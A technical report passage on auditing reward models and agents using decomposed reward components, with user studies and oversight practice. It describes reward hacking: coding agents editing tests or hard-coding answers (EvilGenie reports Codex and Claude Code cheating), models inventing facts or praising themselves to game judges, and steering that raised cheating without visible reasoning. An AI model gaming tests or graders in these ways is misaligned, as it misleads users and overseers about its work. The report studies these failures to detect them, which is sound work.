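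| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Mean rank correlation | −0.256 | −0.027 |

A correlation of 1 would mean the rankings were identical, and 0 would mean they were unrelated. For helpfulness in Skywork-Reward, the last MLP made the largest direct contribution, 5.60, but replacing its output hardly changed the score. Replacing the first MLP's output changed the score by 30.31, although its direct contribution was unremarkable. Nadaf attributes this to redundancy, since parallel routes can make up for a late part, while everything downstream depends on the early parts. An early part's direct contribution also excludes its effects through later parts.

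These results come from six comparisons, one response pair for each quality in each model, so the exact correlations could easily change with more pairs. By default, the library also uses the average of ArmoRM's 19 heads, which leaves out the gate. The general warning still seems sound, because the reason for the disagreement applies to any deep network of this design.

Nadaf's results concern internal parts, not attribute heads. Only a weighted sum follows the heads, so nothing can compensate for a missing head. If an auditor deletes the helpfulness term from the worked comparison and leaves the other weights alone, A's lead changes by exactly 0.050. The heads' contributions to the grade are therefore reliable in a way that the internal parts' contributions are not. What produced the heads' scores is still an open problem, and Nadaf's results are a reason to prefer studying it by changing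 the response rather than by tracing contributions back through the network.

### Accuracy compared with single-score models

In 2024 the evidence was mixed on whether explainable reward models performed as well as single-score ones. ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the single-score model that supplied its network, but it had also been trained on much more data, so the gain can't be attributed to the heads alone. On RM-Bench, a benchmark built by Liu and colleagues, the single-score model Skywork-Reward came first with 70.1%, ahead of the multi-head models Nemotron (69.5%) and ArmoRM (67.8%). Nemotron did better than Skywork-Reward where the wrong answer had the more appealing style (56.1% compared with 46.6%), but it was also about forty times larger.

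ProbeRM has since outscored these older models on most tests. On most RewardBench 2 questions, the model must pick the one right answer out of four. In the other three tests it compares two responses at a time, and in the last of these the correct choice is the response that school subject teachers preferred.

| Model, with 8 billion parameters | Heads | RewardBench 2 | JudgeBench | RM-Bench | Teachers' preferences |
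|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward (2024) | 1 | 71.5% | 60.8% | 70.0% | 56.5% |
| OffsetBias (2024) | 1 | 64.8% | 63.5% | 71.3% | 55.9% |
| ArmoRM (2024) | 19 | 65.4% | 53.4% | 67.6% | 53.6% |
| ProbeRM (2026) | 5 | 69.5% | 65.3% | 73.0% | 64.4% |

Skywork-Reward still leads on RewardBench 2. The single-score models in this comparison are also two years older than ProbeRM, so the table doesn't show how multi-head models compare with the best single-score models of late 2026.

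For a fairer comparison that changed only the number of heads, Wang, Wu and colleagues trained a single head on the average of the five ratings, using the same frozen features. Averaged over the four tests, the five-head version scored 66.0% against the single head's 65.9% with the smaller network, and 68.1% against 67.0% with the larger one. Separate scores therefore did not reduce accuracy and may have improved it slightly.

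This near-tie is what one would expect from the mathematics. If the heads were purely linear and the team had fitted them by least squares, the average of five heads would be identical to one head fitted to the average rating:

$$\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}y_k=(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}\Big(\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}y_k\Big)$$

Here each row of *X* holds the features of one response, and $y_k$ holds the ratings for quality *k*. ProbeRM's heads differ from this ideal mainly in that their outputs are squeezed and their training error is less sensitive to outliers. The identity holds whether the five sets of ratings describe five distinct qualities or repeat one general impression, so an auditor can't tell from the accuracy of the final grade which the heads have learned.

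## Explaining a language-model agent's action

Even perfect attribute heads would explain only the reward model's own grades. The agent is a different network, so to explain its actions, an auditor also has to trace how those grades changed it during training.

Suppose a user asks a coding agent to make a failing test pass and tells it not to change the tests. The agent edits the test instead of fixing the bug. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) tested coding agents on problems where they could easily cheat, for example by hard-coding the expected answers or editing the test files. Both OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code cheated.

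### From a score to an action

Suppose the agent's training reward had three components: 10 points if all the tests pass, up to 4 points from a reward model for following instructions, and a penalty of 1 point for a quick edit or 3 for a long search. If the agent searches for a fix, it gets 10 + 4 − 3 = 11 points if the fix works and 0 + 4 − 3 = 1 if it fails. If the agent edits the test instead, it gets 10 + 4 − 1 = 13 points if the reward model doesn't detect the edit and 10 + 0 − 1 = 9 if it does.

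These sums explain the scores completely, but they don't determine what the agent learns from them. GRPO's training signal is the number of standard deviations by which an attempt's reward lies above or below its group's average. A positive signal makes the attempt more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The same successful fix can get either:

| Rewards in the group | Signal for the successful fix, which earned 11 |
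|---|---|
| 13, 11, 9, 1 | +0.55 |
| 13, 13, 11, 9 | −0.30 |

In the second group, two edits went unnoticed, so training discourages the honest fix even though its reward and every component of that reward are the same as before.

The agent also learns from many tasks, and it may pick up a cue that was only correlated with reward. For example, editing a test is correct when the user has asked for new behaviour and the test still checks the old. An agent trained on such tasks might learn to edit tests that contradict the request, or to edit whichever file the error message mentions. Both habits could earn the same rewards in training, so the scores can't show which one the agent learned.

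*Unlocking the Critic* (2026) gives an example from mathematics. The researchers froze a critic from an ordinary PPO run and used its estimate of correctness as the only reward for further training. The estimate also depended on the length of the answer, and the policy exploited this. Its results rose above those of ordinary PPO and then fell back. The policy could no longer exploit length once the researchers corrected the score for it and reduced the score to a yes or no. A chart that labelled the original score "correctness" would have hidden that the policy was learning to exploit length.

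Once training ends, the agent normally runs without a reward model or critic. Its network takes in the conversation and produces the next piece of text. If an auditor later gives the edit to the reward model and gets a low score for following instructions, the score shows that the edit broke the instruction, but not whether the instruction affected the agent's choice. However, some systems generate several candidate actions and use a scoring model to pick one. In those systems, the scores explain the selection, but not why the agent proposed those candidates.

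### What each training method leaves behind

How much an auditor can learn about why an agent chose an action depends on the training method. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) compares the models that each method needs. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the simplest of the three methods below, trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

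| Method | Models in training | What an auditor may be able to recover |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, critic, reference model, and a reward model or automatic checker | Scores for finished attempts, and forecasts from unfinished ones |
| GRPO | The same, without the critic | Scores for several attempts at each task |
| DPO | Policy and reference model | The preference pairs, and how training changed the probability of each response |

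A PPO critic is useful only if the developer saved it from the same point in training as the policy. It also usually has a single output. *T1* (2026), which trains an agent to work through a computer's command line, uses a critic that is as large as the policy and has one value head. The reward comes at the end and is not discounted, so the critic is trained to predict the final score from what has happened so far. For the coding agent, such a critic could predict a total of 10 but couldn't divide that total among tests, instructions and cost.

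GRPO produces no forecasts, and it applies one signal to every token, or piece of text, in an attempt. A good diagnosis of the bug and a forbidden edit therefore get the same credit if they occur in the same attempt. But if the developer logged the reward components separately, an auditor can recalculate the signals without one component. In the second group above, removing the cost changes the rewards from 13, 13, 11 and 9 to 14, 14, 14 and 10. The signal for the honest fix changes from −0.30 to +0.58, so the cost component had caused training to discourage that fix. Repeating this over many groups would show which components encouraged test editing, although an agent trained without the cost would also have made different attempts.

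With DPO, an auditor can calculate an implicit reward. In theory, a policy that maximises reward *r* with a penalty for drifting from its reference model satisfies

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\text{constant}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the response and β the strength of the penalty. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raised the probability of editing the test from 2% to 20% while lowering that of a fix from 40% to 30%. The edit's implicit reward is then 0.26 higher than the fix's. This shows which way training pushed the model, but the number is only a restatement of the change in probabilities. It can't explain the change or divide it between objectives.

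### Rebuilding value heads from logged runs

If no suitable critic exists, an auditor can fit new heads to recorded runs, as with the lander, but the new heads played no part in shaping the policy. The coding agent would need separate heads for tests, instructions and cost. Each head would predict its component's final total from an unfinished run.

They may also be poor at judging individual steps. In their TPPO experiments, Wang and colleagues found that ordinary critics were near chance at identifying whether a step in a maths answer helped or hurt. The team also trained new critics with the policy fixed, which removed the difficulty of a changing policy. Two standard versions still got the direction of change right only 50.5% and 50.7% of the time. TPPO's own critic, which adds up a contribution from each token instead of estimating every value afresh, reached 52.7%, or 53.9% on the clearer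 changes.

A value head trained on outcomes can misjudge a decisive step, partly because every point in a run has the same training target, the final outcome. The head can learn which of thousands of tokens made the difference only by comparing many runs. In one answer, a false claim cut the true chance of success by 0.99, but a PPO critic predicted a rise of 0.04.

The problem also affects agents that use tools. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, sampled several possible actions from the same point in a task and ran each one several times to estimate its value. They then checked whether a PPO critic ranked pairs of actions correctly. Its accuracy fell towards chance for decisions far from the end of the task. Its forecasts of the return also got worse with distance, but less severely.

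It therefore seems best to use rebuilt heads to search the logs for suspicious decisions, and then rerun the alternatives before putting any numbers in an explanation.

### Critics with more than one head

Liu and colleagues responded to this problem with SCALE, a training method they released in October 2026. Its critic has one head that forecasts the return and another that forecasts the probability of completing the task. If *p* is that probability, each action's immediate success credit is

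$$\delta_t^S=p_{t+1}-p_t$$

SCALE combines this credit with the changes at later steps, giving less weight to distant ones, and adds the result to the ordinary advantage:

$$A_t=A_t^{\text{return}}+\beta\,c\,A_t^{\text{success}}$$

Here β is a fixed weight, and *c* measures the reliability of the success head from 0 to 1. *c* is the product of two scores, one for the size of the head's errors and one for how well its forecasts track differences in outcome. Suppose half of the runs succeed, so that always forecasting 50% gives a mean squared error of 0.25. If the success head has an error of 0.15 and no overall bias, both scores are 0.4 and *c* is 0.16, so the success credit gets 16% of its full weight.

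The method worked well for training. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 97.4% of the simulated household tasks in ALFWorld, compared with 80.4% for PPO and 94.5% for the best rival methods. On BFCL-v4, a test of tool use, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 51.75% with both heads, 43.25% without the success head and 29.75% without the return head, compared with 36.25% for PPO. Without the success head, the formula above reduces to PPO's, but the model still scored 7 points higher than PPO, so part of the gain seems to have another source.

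Liu and colleagues present SCALE as a training aid. They measure task performance, training time and critic accuracy, and report that SCALE ranks actions better, but these results don't show whether the heads explain an agent's choices. The heads also don't divide the reward into parts. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task and there is no discounting, both heads forecast the same quantity, so a chart that added them would count success twice. The reliability score is also limited because it measures how well the head forecasts outcomes overall, and the team found that a critic can do this reasonably well while failing to rank actions.

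What counts as success also depends on how the task defines it. If the coding agent succeeds whenever the visible tests pass, editing the test might raise the forecast probability of success from 0.50 to 0.95, and the edit would earn an immediate credit of +0.45.

Other critics have several heads for reasons unrelated to objectives. *VETTA* (2026) uses separate heads for whole turns and single tokens. *Beyond Token-Level Policy Gradients for Complex Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2026) combines heads attached to predictions of several upcoming tokens. *CDE* (Dai, Song and colleagues, 2025) trains every head to estimate the same quantity, but on a different random sample of the data. The heads tend to disagree where data is scarce, and the method rewards the policy for exploring there.

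An auditor who finds a critic with five outputs therefore has to check what each one learned to predict. If CDE's heads output 6, 7 and 2, the spread indicates uncertainty about one value, not a conflict between three objectives. A critic could combine the two designs, with several resampled heads for each reward component, to put an error bar on each bar of the chart.

### Comparing the edit with a fix

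To explain the coding agent's choice, an auditor first has to decide what counts as an action. It could be a single token, a tool call such as a command that writes to a file, or a plan that takes dozens of calls. A token is usually too small. Changing the first token of a file name might have a large effect or none, since the agent can still open the original file afterward. A tool call is a more natural unit because nothing outside the conversation changes until the call runs. Liu and colleagues likewise treat everything the agent writes before the environment responds as one action.

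Fixing a bug takes several calls. If the auditor forces only the first, which opens the source file, the agent may go straight back to editing the test, and the estimated values of fixing the bug and editing the test would appear nearly equal. The auditor can instead hold the agent to each plan for longer, for example by making the test files read-only in the runs used to estimate the value of fixing the bug.

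The forced-action test requires restoring the saved state. For a coding agent, this includes files, installed packages, running programs, databases, and any outside services the agent has changed. The auditor must also roll back the conversation, including the agent's written reasoning. If the agent has already written that it will change the test, forcing a fix at that point puts it in a situation it would rarely meet. The auditor should restart before that reasoning and assign the plans at random. Sorting the new runs by what the agent chose would be misleading, because the agent may attempt a fix mainly when the bug looks easy.

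Suppose 40 runs of each plan give these averages:

| Component | Edit the test | Fix the bug | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 9.5 | 6 | +3.5 |
| Instruction following | 1.5 | 4 | −2.5 |
| Cost | −1 | −3 | +2 |
| Composite | 10 | 7 | +3 |

The tests pass in 38 runs with the edit and 24 with the fix, so the difference in the tests component has a margin of error of about 1.7. The fix would score higher without that component, 1 to 0.5, while removing the cost component would still leave the edit ahead, 11 to 10. Under the training reward, the edit was therefore better because it was more likely to make the tests pass.

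"Tests passed" covers only the tests the agent can see. *SpecBench* (2026), a set of 30 large programming tasks, measures the gap between passing visible tests and producing software that works. In some cases, agents stored the visible tests' answers in a lookup table instead of writing the program. The auditor can add hidden tests as a component with a weight of zero. The edit would fail nearly all of these, which would show that its advantage came from a flaw in the reward. For detecting cheating alone, Gabor and colleagues found that a language-model judge worked well in clear cases and that hidden tests added little.

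The table doesn't show why this agent edited the test. If the chance of passing was the reason, the agent should edit the test less often when the bug is easy to fix. Suppose it edits the test in 60% of runs with a hard bug and 58% with an easy one, but in only 5% when the error message doesn't name the test file. The agent would be responding to the file name, and the explanation "it edited the test to get a higher chance of passing" would be wrong even though the table is correct.

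### Value estimates inside the model

A language model has no critic when it acts, but it may have learned something like a value estimate. Researchers look for one by training a small model, called a probe, to predict some quantity from the language model's internal activity. They then alter that activity to see whether its behaviour changes.

In *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. The probes relied on under 1% of the entries in a layer's activity, which the paper calls value neurons. Setting the top 1% to zero in a single layer cut a model's accuracy on a maths test from 75.2% to between 1.2% and 37.0%, depending on the layer. Setting the same number of random entries to zero made almost no difference. In the one layer tested, zeroing value neurons barely affected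 recall of facts.

This shows that the entries matter for reasoning, but not that the model uses them as a forecast, since deleting anything that reasoning depends on would have a similar effect. Xu and colleagues call their causal evidence preliminary and note that the chosen entries may just be ones with unusually large activity. Probes applied before the model began its answer scored 0.67 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, but question length alone scored 0.62. Simple probes may also work less well on models that reason at length. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (2026) reports a score of 0.64 for one such model at its highest reasoning setting, although a more flexible probe reached 0.76.

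*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about choices. The researchers had models choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks, fitted a score for each task to those choices, and trained a probe to predict the scores. In Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions for new tasks had a correlation of 0.87 with the scores. The researchers then steered the model by adding the probe's direction to its activity for one task and subtracting it for the other. Depending on which task got the addition, the model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time. Steering in a random direction had no effect.

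The direction tracks how much the model favours a task in its current role. When the researchers told the model to play an evil character, the probe scored harmful tasks above harmless ones. The probe's score can help predict a choice, but it combines everything behind that preference into one number, like a composite value without its components.

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, show that a positive or negative internal state can affect a model's choice without leaving any sign in the text. While each model read descriptions of two meaningless "zones", the researchers steered its internal activity for one zone to be more positive or negative. They then turned the steering off and asked the model to choose. The text was identical in every condition, and only the stored activity from earlier in the conversation differed, but models favoured the steered zone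 more when the steering had been more positive. The effect was robust in five of seven models. In the one model whose training stages they compared, it emerged mainly during DPO, which uses neither a critic nor a separate reward model.

An auditor can normally restore an agent's state by replaying the same text, which recreates the stored activity. But if the original run included steering or a change of model partway through, the auditor has to restore the stored activity directly.

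Internal states can also affect whether a model cheats. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found directions for 171 emotion words in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model with the "blissful" direction made it more likely to choose an activity, and steering with "hostile" made it less likely. Steering also changed how often the model gamed its tests. According to the news site The Decoder, strengthening "desperate" increased the cheating and "calm" reduced it. In some cases the steered model cheated while its written reasoning remained methodical and composed, so an auditor who read only the text would have missed the cause.

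None of these directions corresponds to a training objective such as passing tests or reducing cost. To look for directions that do, an auditor could train a separate probe on each component's returns in the logged runs, then steer along each probe's direction just before the agent chooses between the edit and the fix. If strengthening the "tests passed" direction made edits more common, and steering by the same amount along random directions didn't, that would be evidence that the agent's network uses the forecast. If a probe predicts returns but steering along its direction has no effect, it may have found information that the agent doesn't use.

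## What people learn from the charts

A chart that has passed every check is useful only if its readers draw the right conclusions from it. Researchers have mostly tested this with volunteers and simple games, usually by asking the volunteers what an agent is trying to do. An auditor also needs to know whether the charts help people spot a bad decision.

### Bars, maps, both or neither

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) studied 124 people at Oregon State University, leaving out computer science students and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent control a tank that had to attack one of four surrounding objects at each decision. The agent gained points for harming enemies and lost points for harming allies or taking damage.

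Each participant saw one of four versions of the screen. The control version showed only the game and the score. Another added bars for six reward components under each possible action. A third added saliency maps, which highlight the parts of the agent's input that most affect its estimates. The fourth had both bars and maps.

At each of 14 decisions, participants predicted what the agent would attack before seeing its action and any explanation, so they could draw only on earlier decisions. At the end, they described how the agent made its choices, and the researchers scored these descriptions on four basic ideas, such as that the agent maximised its score.

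People who saw both bars and maps wrote significantly better descriptions than the control group (p = 0.005). People who saw only bars or only maps did not do significantly better than the control group. When the researchers pooled the groups, people who had seen bars scored higher than those who hadn't (p = 0.012), while the evidence for maps was weaker (p = 0.086). About half of the people who saw bars also saw maps, so the pooled result doesn't show that bars alone are enough.

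People also learned different things from bars and maps. Of the 46 participants who wrote that the agent maximised its score, 36 had seen bars. Of the 15 who noticed that it behaved differently when close to destruction, 10 had seen maps.

The predictions were much less consistent, and no group improved with practice. At four of the decisions, at least 75% of the control group, which saw no explanations, predicted correctly. At some counter-intuitive decisions, no group did better than guessing. At three others, the control group did best and the group with both bars and maps did worst. A control participant could correctly guess that the agent would attack the weakest enemy, while some people with both bars and maps tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

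### An error that eight people noticed

The bars also revealed a fault in the agent's estimates that Anderson and colleagues call "paranoia". Many actions that attacked enemies had large negative values for harming allies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack an ally unless it had no other option. Its value heads had learned by drSARSA, so they still predicted penalties for the random attacks that the agent made only during training.

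Only eight participants pointed out the error, and all eight had seen the bars, so the charts helped reveal a mistake that was hard to detect from the agent's play. But about 60 people saw the bars, and roughly seven in eight of them either missed the error or didn't mention it, though nobody had asked them to look for errors. An auditor could find this error by comparing the forecasts with recorded returns, without relying on a reader to notice it.

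The participant with the highest-scoring description thought that the error had affected the agent's choices. This person wrote that by the third decision, the agent gave its own destruction a positive value because a weakened tank could attack only allies, so it attacked the largest enemy base to take more damage.

### Identifying an agent's priorities

Later studies gave people a narrower task. For *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) trained agents with different priorities, such as a driver that valued speed above changing lanes. For each pair of objectives, participants chose which one the agent preferred, or answered that it was indifferent. The researchers kept results from 127 people for a highway simulator and 159 for Ms. Pac-Man.

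The researchers showed bars to only some participants. They also showed some groups randomly chosen moments and others a summary of moments when the choice of action mattered most, according to the agent's own values.

The bars helped more than the summaries. In both games, each group with bars did better than each group without them (p between 0.014 and 0.018 for the highway, and below 0.001 for Ms. Pac-Man). The summaries helped only in Ms. Pac-Man, and only people who had no bars (p = 0.002). Combining them with bars brought no significant overall gain, though it may have helped when an agent's priorities were close together:

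| Agent | Random moments | Summary | Random moments and bars | Summary and bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver that valued speed, then lane changes | 18% | 26% | 44% | 55% |
| Ms. Pac-Man agent that valued ghosts slightly above dots | 12% | 30% | 20% | 31% |

These are success rates. With three possible answers, guessing would give about 33%, so no group beat guessing for the second agent.

People could also answer correctly from inaccurate forecasts. Septon and colleagues trained the value heads by HRA's rule, so each head's forecasts were calculated as if its own component would control later decisions. Bars showing these forecasts can still show which reward matters most to the agent, and the task required only that. The highway chart also had no bar for collisions, although every driver lost 3 points for a crash. Success on this task is therefore weak evidence that a chart is suitable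 for a safety audit.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023) added a video that showed what followed from the agent's chosen action and from its second-best one. They tested the video and the bars on similar highway drivers:

| Explanation | Correct, 115 people in separate groups | Correct, 49 people who tried each type |
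|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | – |
| Video of both outcomes | 42% | 40% |
| Bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video and bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the video with the bars was significantly better than using either alone in both studies. The extra information helped here, whereas it sometimes overwhelmed people in the tank game. One possible reason is that the video showed the events that the bars measured, so people had less to work out.

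### Confidence and accuracy

People did not necessarily like the explanations that helped them. In the second study by Amitai and colleagues, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last. In their first study, the people who saw only the summary were the least accurate but reported the highest average satisfaction, although the differences in satisfaction were not significant. In the study by Septon and colleagues, bars made participants more accurate but no more confident.

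People can also be confident when their accuracy is low. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, asked 100 people which of four goals a Ms. Pac-Man agent was pursuing. With a chart and description of the rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps, people were right 34.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the improvement over guessing came from an agent trained to lose a life, the only one with negative rewards. People identified that agent's goal 50.5% of the time. With a video of the agent's behaviour in a similar situation, people were right 53.0% of the time across the four goals.

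With the reward chart, "very confident" answers were right 35.5% of the time and "unconfident" ones 30.6%. With a plain description of the agent's next action, "very confident" answers were right less often (20.8%) than "unconfident" ones (28.6%). The chart showed total reward over time, not separate components, so these figures may not apply to component bars. They are still a good reason not to judge an explanation by how well readers say they understood it.

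Few of these participants resembled professional reviewers. The closest were the 54 people in *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2023), who acted as software engineers investigating an agent that managed web servers. Using a dashboard with bars for user satisfaction, revenue and running costs, they answered 76% of the questions correctly, compared with 21% for guessing. But 82% were students or researchers, and only 22 of the 54 correctly answered all the questions that checked whether they understood the instructions.

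The study had no control group, because the researchers thought people without the dashboard could only guess. Its results therefore show that people could find answers on the dashboard, but not how much the bars helped. The later journal version, *A User Study on Explainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Systems* (Metzger, Laufer and colleagues, 2024), added a control group and had 73 participants.

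Language models are used mainly to write such explanations. In TalkToAgent, a language model turns charts into text for engineers. Kim and colleagues evaluated the quality of these explanations but did not measure what readers learned from them. None of the user studies described here used a language model as the reader. One easy test would be to give a model charts with a wrong sign, like the one in Lu and colleagues' robot study, and count how many of the errors it finds.

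### Understanding an agent and catching its mistakes

A reader can understand why an agent chose an action and still approve a bad decision. Someone who correctly read the chart for the car behind the tractor would know why the car waited, but could easily miss that overtaking was better. To catch the mistake, the reader needs information from outside the chart, such as simulator results or a view of the road.

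*Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI* (Khanna, Dodge and colleagues, 2022), a later paper by some of the researchers who ran the tank study, measures fault-finding directly. It distinguishes a failure, which is a decision that a knowledgeable user finds inadequate, from a fault, which is the flawed reasoning behind it. The participants, who knew strategy games but had no background in AI, looked for faults in an agent that planned its moves by searching through possible futures.

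In a study by Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, all the participants could see the agent's search tree, but only some followed a structured review. For each decision they studied, these reviewers wrote down what they thought should happen, what did happen, why it happened and what they had learned. They were almost six times as likely as the others to find any given fault. They made 13.2 problem reports on average, compared with 6.3 in the other group, and a larger share of their reports were correct.

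This is good evidence for the review process but not for the explanations, because both groups had the same ones. The explanations were search trees, not reward bars. None of these studies measured whether reward bars help people catch bad decisions. The closest evidence is the eight people who noticed the error in the tank's estimates.

A direct test would give reviewers a mix of good and bad decisions, classified beforehand by simulating the alternatives, and show the charts to only half of the reviewers. The test would have to count false alarms as well as mistakes caught, since a reviewer who rejects everything catches every bad decision. Some of the charts should be wrong, to find out whether a convincing chart makes people approve decisions they would otherwise have questioned.

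### Designing the display

The tank's chart had six components for each of four actions, or 24 bars. None of these studies varied the number of bars, so any limit is a matter of judgement. A sensible starting point is to compare two actions and show the three or four largest differences, with the full chart available on request. The remaining differences need two bars, one for total advantages and one for total disadvantages. In the tractor example, energy favoured waiting by 0.5 and rules favoured overtaking by 0.5, so a single "other" bar would show zero. The MSX is another way to shorten a chart.

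Differences are also easier to read than full values. Metzger and colleagues offer a version of their chart that subtracts each component's lowest value across the actions from its value for every action. This removes a reward of 100 for staying on mapped roads if every action earns it. But the result depends on how bad the worst action is. If the car could also drive into the tractor, with a collision value of −20, the collision bars would be 19 for waiting and 16 for overtaking, much larger than all the others. Subtracting the collision value for overtaking from the one for waiting gives 3 whether or not the car can drive into the tractor.

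The software could choose the alternative action by asking reviewers what they expected the agent to do before revealing what it did. If their answer differs from the agent's action, they probably want to see the two compared. Dodge and colleagues also use predictions to keep people from passively accepting the agent's actions, although they did not test this step separately. If a simulator is available, a short video of both outcomes is worth adding.

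Each difference should have an error bar, especially since estimates for rejected actions are often poor. If the error bar includes zero, the chart should mark that component as unclear instead of showing which action it favours. The dashboard tested by Metzger and colleagues flags decisions where the agent was uncertain which action to take, but this is different from uncertainty about the estimates themselves. A lead of 1 with an error of 0.1 is a close decision with a reliable estimate, while a lead of 5 with an error of 6 looks decisive but may be wrong. None of these studies tested whether readers use error bars correctly.

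An organisation can guard against unwarranted trust by mixing in cases with known answers, including charts with deliberate errors, and tracking how often each reviewer gets them right. Reviewers should see their own results, because the studies suggest that they can't judge their accuracy from how confident they feel. The chart should also label its bars as predictions and show any simulator results beside them.

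## Using the estimates in oversight

Component values can help with oversight during training, before release and after an incident. Researchers have published examples from training, but the other two uses are mostly still proposals.

### Watching an agent learn

The training software can save a copy of the agent at regular intervals and record each component's influence, forecasts and actual returns. It should calculate influence partly on a fixed set of states. If a car in training moves from city streets to motorways, the average influence of its pedestrian penalty will fall even if the car would treat a pedestrian exactly as before, whereas the average over a fixed set of street scenes will stay the same. The set needs occasional updates because heads can become less accurate for states the agent no longer visits.

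The engineer running the training would normally read these records. There is good reason to pause if a shaping reward still outweighs the goal late in training (as in Lunar Lander), if forecasts stop matching the returns, or if one component rises while another falls. MacGlashan and colleagues, who worked at Sony AI, used influence this way to diagnose the walking robot's slow start. Their examples are benchmark tasks, and public accounts of developers doing the same with a commercial product are hard to find.

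In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to write biographies and rewarded it for the number of facts, the proportion that were true and the overall quality. The model learned to invent facts. Its score for detail rose from 0.30 to 0.96, while its score for correctness fell from 0.23 to 0.11. The sum of the two rose from 0.53 to 1.07, so an engineer who saw only that sum would have thought the model was improving. Because these are rewards and not forecasts, a developer can catch this kind of gaming just by logging the components separately.

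It is harder to catch when the fault lies inside a single component. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied this by adding a known fault to a judge, a language model that grades responses against a list of criteria. The reward was

$$J_{\text{total}}=J_{\text{clean}}+0.5\,b$$

where *b* is 1 if the response has an irrelevant feature, such as praising itself, and 0 otherwise. The average gap between the total and clean scores is therefore half the share of responses with the feature, so a gap of 0.2 means that 40% have it. The team dated the start of gaming to the point where both this gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring responses passed set thresholds.

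Gaming began in six of the eight settings, between steps 68 and 478. On instruction-following tasks, the model started to exploit a bonus for particular words at about step 116 and one for self-praise at about step 478. It tended to exploit a feature sooner if the feature already accompanied good responses, so early gaming looks like real progress to an overseer. In most of these runs, the feature became at least 40% more frequent over the next 100 steps, so a check every few hundred steps could come too late. The model that learned to praise itself in answers about health scored 36.1 on a medical test, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the reward fault.

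In real training, nobody has a clean score to compare with the reward. A developer can approximate one by having people, or an unrelated judge, regrade a small sample of responses at regular intervals. If the reward keeps rising but the new grades don't, the developer should read the responses before training further.

### Reviewing decisions before release

Before release, people who didn't build the agent can read full records for a sample of its decisions. The sample needs some random decisions, to estimate how often the agent goes wrong, and extra ones from rare, dangerous situations. Reviewers might delay the release if a shaping reward determined an important choice, if the safety component never changed the action even in dangerous situations, or if the estimates failed a faithfulness check. The user studies come closest to this practice, but their participants weren't deciding whether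 to release anything.

If 1% of decisions are bad, even a random sample of 300 has a 5% chance of including none of them. Software can help by flagging suspicious decisions, such as those where a shaping reward outweighed safety. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 decisions are bad, and that the flag catches 80% of these but also marks 5% of the rest:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
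| Bad decisions | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Acceptable decisions | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 80 of the 575 alarms, or 14%, are real. At 15 minutes each, checking them all would take about 144 hours. Checking alarms is still much better than reading decisions at random, since 575 random decisions would include only about six bad ones. But reviewers who find six false alarms for every real one may start to dismiss every alarm.

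Reducing false alarms helps more here than catching more bad decisions. If the flag caught all 100 bad decisions, 17% of its alarms would be real. If it still caught 80 but marked only 1% of the acceptable decisions, 45% of its alarms would be real. The share of real alarms falls as the agent improves. If only 0.1% of decisions were bad, the original flag would raise about 508 alarms, of which 8 would be real.

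The reviewers should also read some of the unflagged decisions, because 20 of them are bad. A random sample of 500 would contain only about one of those, so reviewers can use a small sample to detect that the flag misses many bad decisions, but not to confirm that it misses very few.

### Reconstructing a decision after an incident

An investigator can use the record of a harmful decision to work out what needs fixing. If a head's forecast was wrong, the developer should look at the data it learned from. If the forecasts were right and the harmful action did earn more reward, the fault is in the reward. If the actor chose an action that the critic ranked low, the investigator has to study the actor instead of the chart. A near miss could be enough reason to investigate, but the developer must already have been keeping records.

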